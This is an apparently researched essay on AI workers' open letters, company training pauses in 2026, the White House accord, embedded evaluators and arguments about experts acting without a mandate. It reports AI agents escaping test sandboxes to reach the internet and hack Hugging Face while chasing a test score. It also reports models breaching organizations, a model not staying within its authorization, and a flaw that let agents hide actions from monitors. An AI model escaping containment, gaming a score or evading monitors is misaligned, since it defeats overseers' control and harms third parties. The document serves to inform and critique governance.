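Neither ruling settled whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a mass scale. Amodei and his critics agree that Congress should decide this, but it had not done so. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

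## AI workers' letters and company pauses

### The Asilomar AI principles

In January 2017, nine years before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, AI researchers met at Asilomar to agree on rules of their own. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, organised the conference, which was called Beneficial AI. CSER (2017), a Cambridge University research centre whose three co-founders took part, describes it as the sequel to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. According to IIIM (2017), an Icelandic institute whose director attended, the 150 participants included Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Alphabet's chairman, Eric Schmidt.

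The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that small groups looked for basic principles everyone could accept. The organizers kept the 23 that at least 90 percent of participants supported. Most are very general, but two anticipate the arguments of 2026. One is that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and the other is that AI systems that improve themselves should be strictly controlled.

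The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) counts 5,720 signatures and calls the principles among the most influential of their kind. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018 in a resolution with no legal force. They may well have influenced later codes of AI ethics, but they did not prevent a race, and Musk added another competitor, xAI, in 2023. The biologists in 1975 had wanted to resume work they had stopped, and the NIH was ready to turn their statement into conditions for grants. The AI researchers of 2017 had not stopped any work, and no funder enforced their principles.

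### Three letters, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, but no frontier company announced a pause in response. The eleven signers who began the 1974 halt included the people best able to do the experiments. Few of the 2023 signers ran a leading laboratory, so most were asking others to stop.

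In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks the 2023 idea "made little sense". He argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research but a weaker one about institutions, because the inspectors and laws he now wants take years to set up, and people could have started on them in 2023.

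In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn". They wanted AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after those routes had failed. Contracts had limited what they could say, somewhat as military secrecy had limited the Met Lab's scientists, though they risked their jobs and shares rather than a charge under the Espionage Act. California's 2025 transparency law gave some AI workers legal protection when they report catastrophic risks.

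The Future of Life Institute's third appeal, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". The second condition resembles the public approval that the Franck Report called for before any attack on Japan, and it is just as unclear how to measure it. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

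### Two letters from inside the companies

Workers then wrote two much larger letters in 2026. In the first, "We Will Not Be Divided", nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen the limits on their AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they kept signing after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. This letter is the closest match to the Szilard petition, since people who had helped build a technology were objecting to how the military would use it.

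The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and at least one other company. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

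The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that Amodei was one of them. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By automated AI development they meant AI systems building better AI systems.

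Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says the signers asked for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and offered to help with government-led work. In 1945 Szilard had softened his petition and gained only 11 signatures. This letter's mild request seems to have won far more support, including from the signers' bosses, but it also made the letter easy to endorse without changing anything.

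Asking for tools first made sense because nobody yet had a good way to check how fast a rival company was training. Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if two companies would both rather slow down together than race, each does better by racing, because it wins the market if the rival slows down and avoids losing it if the rival doesn't. So both race. They can escape if each can see whether the other is keeping its promise to slow down.

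| | Szilard petition, July 1945 | "We Will Not Be Divided", early 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the problem | Project staff and a few officials | Anyone who followed the news | The public in outline, company staff in detail |
| Whom the signers addressed | President Truman | Their own employers | The US government |
| Public at the time | No, secret until 1957 | Yes | Yes |
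| Bound anyone | No | No | No |
| Who could check the facts | People with clearance | Partly the public, but not secret contract talks | Mostly the companies |
| What became of it | An official filed it before Truman saw it | OpenAI still made its deal with the Pentagon | Amodei took up its aim in September |

Publishing a letter keeps officials from suppressing it but doesn't oblige anyone to answer it. Apart from the threat to quit, the workers of 2026 had little more power over their employers than Szilard had over Truman.

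### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter he had signed and wrote that the companies must slow down now. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also worried him, because he thought that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

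1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices, including during training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

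Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. That step lets others check a company's promises, but it doesn't slow development. Members of Berg's committee, by contrast, stopped their own experiments first and then asked others to join them. Amodei could answer that biologists could trust each other to notice a cheat, who would have had to publish the work to gain anything from it, while an AI company can train a model in secret and sell it. He also notes that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

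The third step contains a tension because Amodei wants both an agreement and controls on what China can obtain. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that a slowdown doesn't let it catch up. In 1945 Groves had hoped to protect an American lead by controlling uranium ore, while the Franck committee thought that only an agreement would work. China may not see why it should slow down while America works to keep it behind.

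Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Musk also approved, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted research would slow and suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the agents escaped from a company's own tests.

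Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company gains from a rule that keeps every company in its current position, which is a reason to distrust the rule it prefers even if its chief executive is sincere. Amodei also asked for government limits, so he and Karpf disagree less about who should eventually set the pace than about how much to rely on the companies until then.

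### The pauses of 2026

By the time of the essay, OpenAI had already paused some of its work. Altman said in late July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to stop training. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had halted reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also done so because early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety rules.

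Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the time to isolate untrusted code, restrict network access and extend automatic monitoring to more of its models' activity. Staff now have to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and OpenAI said the stricter standards had significantly delayed its research. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

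Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. This time it suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. They reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October,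 but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do.

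| | 1974 moratorium | OpenAI, summer 2026 | Anthropic, summer 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A hazard that nobody had demonstrated | The Hugging Face attack and signs of Astra's cyber abilities | Breaches of three organizations during tests | A model's escape to the internet |
| Who knew of the danger | Biologists first, then the public | The company first, then the public | The company first, then the public | The company first, then the public |
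| Whom it addressed | Scientists everywhere | OpenAI's own staff | Anthropic's own staff | OpenAI's own staff |
| Public | Yes, from the start | Yes, with details in August | Yes, on 31 August | Yes, but the restart only three weeks later |
| Whom it bound | Nobody formally, though the whole field complied | OpenAI only | Anthropic only | OpenAI only |
| Who could verify it | Rivals, who shared results and materials | Mainly OpenAI | Mainly Anthropic | Mainly OpenAI |
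| Length | Seven months | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Several weeks | 11 days |
| What ended it | A vote at Asilomar | OpenAI's decision | Anthropic's decision | OpenAI's decision |

### One company's pause and a whole field's halt

A company that pauses its own product gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. A company that pauses alone also decides what the pause covers and when it ends, and outsiders mostly have to take its word. When a whole field halts, no member gains on the others, everyone knows the terms, and no member can lift them alone. During the 1974 halt, no laboratory could openly have raced ahead with the experiments the others had put off.

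A pause by one company can still work against some dangers. OpenAI's immediate problem was that its own agents were breaking out of its computers, and it could reduce that risk without anyone else's cooperation. Amodei's other worry, that AI will improve faster than people can learn to control it, is about the whole industry, so an 11-day pause at one company hardly reduces that risk.

The 1974 halt also came before any accident, while both of OpenAI's pauses followed one, although the company's concern about Astra's abilities was partly a precaution. Pausing was easier for the biologists in one respect, because they gave up a few experiments, while a frontier company that stops training gives up most of its progress.

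Outsiders could check little of what OpenAI fixed. On 22 October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes, according to the Straits Times.

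### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms.

The accord has four layers of oversight, none of which limits how fast companies may train models. Companies monitor their models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies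 will meet regularly to develop standards.

The closest precedent for the accord is the NIH's adoption of the Asilomar rules. In both cases the government took up standards that the experts had largely shaped themselves. But the NIH could withhold grants, whereas a company that ignores the accord risks only its reputation. The accord includes six companies, so it comes closer to covering the whole field than any single pause did, but it leaves out other developers, including the Chinese ones.

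### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators did gain access, on different terms at each company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

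Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes those limits. METR can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, generally, the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and if METR finds the cuts excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut. Readers of the Franck Report in 1946 had no warning that the Army had cut its plainest sentences.

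Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." More importantly, bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Cambridge's 1977 ordinance gave the city's health board the right to approve a community member on each laboratory's biohazards committee, and neither Harvard nor MIT could take that right away.

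OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will test whether models covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyze models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. METR now has a role at both companies. This helps it compare them, but it also makes public knowledge of both depend heavily on one small nonprofit.

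Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo insisted on being free to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, a right it regards as essential. In September Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several researchers think the arrangement falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

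The critics seem to have read the promise correctly, though the evaluators may still find things that OpenAI missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but thinks OpenAI may be walking back Altman's pledge. He observes that the company's announcement cited the White House accord, which OpenAI plausibly satisfies, but left out the pledge, which it does not satisfy. A weak official standard can make it easier for a company to drop a stronger promise.

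### The proposal for a law

In November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and asked for legislation. He still thinks pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The law he outlines would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and pace progress at the frontier. Anthropic says it has taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily.

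Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* explains that Amodei intends the five elements as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override the states. Mowshowitz doubts the larger strategy. Amodei admits that a leading company accelerates the whole field, and Mowshowitz thinks the safety practices it spreads in return are still badly inadequate. Whether those practices justify the acceleration depends on how good they are, and the evaluators' reports may provide the first independent evidence of their quality.

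California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its evaluators. Rob Bonta, the state's elected attorney general, said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A court can rule on what OpenAI has already done, but the speed limits that Amodei wants would have to come from a legislature.

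## Arguments for and against experts acting without a mandate

Until a legislature sets limits like these, AI companies will keep making choices that affect everyone, as the physicists of the 1940s and the biologists of the 1970s did. People who act without a mandate can appeal to six arguments. Some justify giving a warning or advice, and others justify halting one's own work, but only one or two come close to justifying a decision on everyone's behalf.

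### The duty to warn

Someone who sees a danger that others cannot should warn them, if the warning could help and would do less harm than silence. Franck's committee relied on this duty in 1945. It needed no authority to warn the US government, because the government remained free to ignore the warning, as it did. Even Teller, who told Szilard that the bomb's makers should have no voice in its use, wanted the public to have the facts.

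Strictly speaking, the Met Lab scientists owed this warning to the people who might die, above all the residents of Japanese cities, but they could legally tell only their own government. Berg's committee came closer to warning the people at risk in 1974, when it published its worries and called a press conference. A warning can also have unwanted effects. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt helped start the project that built the bomb the Met Lab scientists were protesting six years later, so choosing whom to warn is itself a small use of power.

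AI company leaders have less exclusive knowledge than the atomic scientists had in 1945. The statement on extinction risk that several of them signed in 2023 is public. But only insiders know how unreleased models behave and how often their safeguards fail, so the duty to warn requires companies to report such failures promptly more than it requires them to predict catastrophe. The duty also supports giving advice, if the advisers state reasons that others can check. It doesn't support making the decision, because knowing about a danger doesn't give someone the right to decide how others should respond to it.

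### Whether knowing best makes anyone boss

An old argument against democracy would justify much more than a warning. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets it out in four steps:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If so, the people who know the answers should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

Many democrats deny the first or second step. The philosopher David Estlund thinks neither denial settles the matter, and he rejects the third step. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls that step the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He too uses the example of the doctor who needs the patient's consent.

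Most people never consented to their government either, so Estlund needs another basis for its authority. He proposes that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, a category that excludes crazy and vicious views but includes many mistaken ones. Even if the pope knows God's will, atheists can reasonably doubt that he does, so Catholic doctrine cannot justify coercing them.

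The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006) that "because I know best" seems a better answer than "because there are more of us", and he suspected that Estlund's test was close to circular. But Estlund defends majorities by comparing them to a jury, not by their size. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because a trial tends to find the truth and reasonable people can accept it as a procedure. Tossing a coin would be just as fair, but it wouldn't have the same authority. This answers Caplan's point about numbers better than his point about circularity, since somebody still has to decide which views are qualified.

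In a reply discussed in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan says he doesn't claim that expertise gives anyone a right to rule, only that incompetent people have no right to power over others. If he is right, that might justify restricting the vote, but it wouldn't entitle experts to power because they had built something.

The calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere illustrates Estlund's objection. Bethe's and Fermi's expertise gave others a reason to believe them about nitrogen nuclei, but no reason to let them decide how much doubt was acceptable. AI company leaders are in a weaker position, because qualified people dispute even their technical claims about the risk.

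### Dahl on guardians

Estlund accepts that experts exist but denies that this entitles them to rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that anyone had the expertise that ruling would require. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture in Chile adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he argues against "guardianship", or rule by a specially qualified elite. He chose nuclear weapons because they seemed to offer the best case for guardianship, since few policies are as complex or affect as many people.

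Dahl argued that experts acting as guardians of the public would need moral understanding, knowledge of how the world works, and the will to put the public good above their own. He saw no reason to think that nuclear planners had special moral competence, and thought their specialized work might even dull their moral sense. They were not trained to judge whether threatening cities was permissible, or when surrender would be better than war.

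Dahl also found the experts' practical knowledge less impressive than it looked. American planners had put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics using common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did, which made arms control harder. As late as 1982, the center that was supposed to warn of an attack on North America lacked reliable emergency power. The official who looked after the President's briefcase of nuclear codes wrote that no president he served could open it, because only aides and the head of the White House Military Office had the combination.

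Dahl also argued that experts have no special skill at choosing between risks. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain, while another had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first program. When the psychologists described the same programs in different words, most people chose the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. Dahl then imagined two defense strategies. One offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war forever, but if war came, it would kill nearly every American. The other makes war considerably more likely, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. He thought no expert could say which strategy was correct.

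His argument about risk applies directly to the people who approved the Trinity test, and to companies that decide whether a model is safe enough to release. His warnings about guardians apply less well. He was attacking rulers from whom the people could take power back only by revolution, unlike a committee of biologists that halted a few experiments for seven months. He also defended democracy because people learn from their mistakes when they govern themselves. That is a good reason to let the public decide about most technologies, but neither the public nor experts could learn from a mistake that nobody survives.

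### Questions that science cannot answer

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, offered a way to separate what experts can settle from what they can't. Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science*, calls a question "trans-scientific" if people can put it to science but science cannot answer it. He gives three reasons why this happens:

- The answer may cost too much. Testing directly whether 150 millirems of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent would take about eight billion mice.
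- The subject may vary too much. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had to guess what one man, Nikita Khrushchev, would do.
- The question may be about values, such as which branch of science deserves more money.

The chance of a very unlikely disaster is also trans-scientific. Engineers might calculate that a reactor has one chance in ten million of a catastrophic accident each year. To check this directly, they would have to run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years, and even then they would expect only one accident. They also cannot prove that their calculation includes every way a reactor might fail.

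The calculation about the atmosphere was scientific in its treatment of known reactions, but trans-scientific where the Los Alamos scientists admitted that some other mode of burning might exist. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, usefully separates questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet. Later measurements settled one question of the second kind, how readily nitrogen nuclei react. Better experiments may likewise show how well people can supervise future AI systems, but they cannot show how large a risk of losing control is acceptable.

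Weinberg thought scientists had a crucial duty to say where science ends. The Scientific Panel did this in June 1945, but only after giving its verdict. For questions beyond that point, he favored hearings where opponents question each other before an impartial body, much like those the Cambridge review board held four years later. He admitted that public debate can make every remote danger sound likely, but he believed that open argument had made American reactors safer. Soviet engineers, who faced no such debate, had built pressurized-water reactors without containment shells until shortly before he wrote. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was of another type, but it also lacked full containment. His argument supports experts who advise, provided they state the limits of what they know.

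### When no institution is ready

Experts can also argue that a danger has arrived before any institution can handle it, that someone has to act in the meantime, and that only they understand the problem. Dworkin made the first of these claims in his account of Asilomar, arguing that legal institutions learn of a discovery only after it has happened and become public, and that they cannot control its international effects. He concluded that society needed new institutions, not that scientists should fill the gap permanently, and he mentioned a proposed "Science Court" as one experiment.

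The 1974 moratorium is the best example of experts filling such a gap. It covered only a short list of experiments and came with the promise of a meeting, so it was a stopgap in practice as well as in name.

The main objection is that whoever acts first influences which institutions follow, as the Asilomar scientists did when the NIH adopted their rules. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes a similar objection to essays by AI leaders, which present artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) as the next stage of history. It argues that futures with a different pace or different institutions "simply do not appear" in these essays. The paper was published in February, and Amodei's September call for a slower pace doesn't fit its description well, but even he wrote as someone who expected his company to stay at the frontier.

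Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, argues that professions also govern themselves through habits and norms, so the choice is not only between state control and leaving scientists alone. For example, from 2020 a leading AI research conference required authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. She adds that the market cannot govern extinction risks, because no insurer could pay out afterwards.

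Norms like these leave a legislature free to act later, which makes them easier to justify than a product already in use worldwide. The claim that no institution is ready also becomes less true with time. Cambridge passed an ordinance about seven months after its first hearing, and California has already passed a law on frontier AI. The claim supports halting work and writing temporary rules, but the people who rely on it should say when their authority will end.

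### Someone worse will do it

This argument comes closest to justifying experts who go ahead and build:

1. Someone will build the technology whatever we do.
2. They would use it worse than we would.
3. If we build it first, we can prevent or reduce the harm.
4. So we may build it, even without a mandate.

In 1942 Manhattan Project physicists had good reason to believe the first two premises, because German scientists had discovered fission and Germany was doing uranium research. The first premise was false. That year the German Army decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany never attempted a large-scale project. The Allies learned this only in late 1944. The physicists were still entitled to act on the evidence they had, but their justification depended on having a rival and should have ended once there was none. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist,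 left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had no bomb. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs against Japan.

AI companies do have rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him, and argues that only global coordination could halt it. Each company treats its rivals as the "someone worse" who would build the technology if it didn't, so the same argument would justify all of them.

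The third premise is the hardest to establish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless rival has a 50 percent chance of building a system that carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If a careful company stays out, the total risk is 10 percent. If it builds a system with a 5 percent risk and this stops the rival, the total falls to 5 percent. But if the rival carries on as before, the total rises to about 14.5 percent, treating the two risks as independent. If competition makes the rival certain to build, the total reaches 24 percent. The careful company therefore reduces the total risk only if it also slows the rival down or makes the rival's system safer.

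The argument that a rival will build the technology anyway can justify building it in an emergency, if the rival will in fact go ahead. But it also gives the builder a reason to seek an agreement, since the argument would no longer hold if the rival kept one. Someone who relies on the argument without seeking an agreement is probably using it as an excuse.

### The elected government should decide

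The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues against self-authorization. It has an interest in the question because it invests in OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, and in military suppliers such as Anduril. Its *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, written after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes a hypothetical in which a private company called McBombalds built the atomic bomb. Truman wants to buy two bombs to avoid invading Japan. The company offers him a demonstration, or a bomb with a switch that disables it over cities, while keeping an unrestricted arsenal for itself.

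The essay argues that once such a weapon exists, the only remaining question is whom to trust with it. It concedes that the American government may not always be the best steward, but says that critics of government control must explain why someone else deserves the power, and that until they do, "America is all we have".

The story makes a good point, since voters can remove a president but not a company's board. It works less well against Anthropic, because the government could buy from its competitors, which Truman could not have done. The story also assumes that the choice in 1945 was between the bomb and an invasion, although Bard, Szilard and others had proposed alternatives. Whether to build the AI systems that worry people most is still an open question, because those systems do not exist yet. Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all.

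The larger problem is that a government represents only its own citizens. The residents of Hiroshima had no vote in American elections, and the AI risk that company leaders describe would affect people everywhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states seeking more international influence will commission the most powerful AI, which would serve their interests instead of humanity's. Governments can also misuse science against their own people. Dworkin cited a news report that the United States had injected plutonium into 18 people to study its effects.

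Even citizens often have little control over their own country's nuclear weapons. Dahl wrote in 1953 that "the political processes of democracy do not operate effectively" in atomic energy policy (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Van Buuren's more recent *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* examines different ideas about what nuclear strategy requires and concludes that none makes weapons policy sufficiently compatible with democracy. An elected government still has a better claim than a company to decide how its own army uses AI, but that claim doesn't extend to accepting a worldwide risk on everyone else's behalf.

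### Who could authorize advanced AI

Recent papers look for a source of authority other than companies or a single president. *The Right to AI* (2025) starts from the principle that people affected by public decisions should have a say in them. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, applies a similar idea to Anthropic's constitution for Claude. He distinguishes transparency from legitimacy, arguing that a company gains no democratic authority by publishing its rules and thinking hard about them. He proposes a "Public Constitutional AI", whose rules the public would help draft.

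*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes how such a system might work. A public body, such as a city council, a professional order, or an industry group that a regulator supervises, would openly adopt a model's rules, publish its reasons, and amend the rules by public procedures. Only matters above a certain importance would need this process. Cambridge did something similar for laboratories in 1977. The system would work better for rules about how a model treats its users than for the decision to train the model, because a company could do the training elsewhere.

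*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that prominent researchers set a much higher standard and consider it impermissible to develop superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. Their reasoning resembles the surgeon's case, since everyone would bear the physical risk. But Estlund points out that theories based on consent treat a yes given under threat as void and have no condition that voids a refusal. Applied strictly, the standard would let any one person veto the technology, and no government has ever had everyone's consent. Broad agreement among states, with real opposition from few people, is a more workable standard, although it would expose some people to a risk they had refused.

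Rost asks whether a superintelligent AI could legitimately hold a limited share of authority. Democracies already delegate power to central banks and courts, and this works because legislatures can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. Rost judges a superintelligence against six conditions, including accountability, and finds that it fails four. He thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures. The other two, that citizens could not follow its reasoning and could not effectively contest its power, would need new political theory. If he is right, Altman's suggestion that people will probably need superintelligence to work out how to govern it fairly is seriously risky, because the public would have to trust advice it couldn't check. People can still understand what AI companies do, however, and take power from them.

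### Holding back is a choice too

Experts who can affect an outcome will influence it whether they act or not, and they bear some responsibility either way. Lacking a mandate therefore seems to count as much against holding back as against going ahead. In the dispute over nuclear weapons that Dahl describes, some opponents of deterrence wanted the United States to destroy its arsenal unilaterally, and defenders of deterrence replied that this would itself create a risk of war or end in surrender to the Soviet Union. David Baltimore made the same point on a smaller scale when he complained about the Cambridge rules.

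People need a mandate to impose a risk on others, but they usually don't need one to refrain from doing something. A chemist who decides not to develop a drug may deprive patients of something valuable, but has not treated anyone without consent. The case for a mandate is stronger when others already depend on the work or when a whole field stops together. The 1974 moratorium therefore needed official backing more than Berg's private decision to postpone his own experiment did.

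A pause can usually be reversed, but some experiments cannot. If the physicists had postponed the Trinity test for a month, they could still have carried it out later. If they had been wrong that it would not ignite the atmosphere, nobody could have corrected the mistake. Delay would also have done harm, since people were dying in the war every day. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) argues that creating AGI needs a better justification than "we can, therefore we should", though it does not call for a ban. Its argument relies on the speculative claim that general intelligence may harm a species in the long run, but the builders would bear the burden of proof even without that claim, because they are exposing others to danger. On this view, OpenAI needed no one's permission to stop training in September 2026, but it owed the public reasons that outsiders could check before it started again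 in October.
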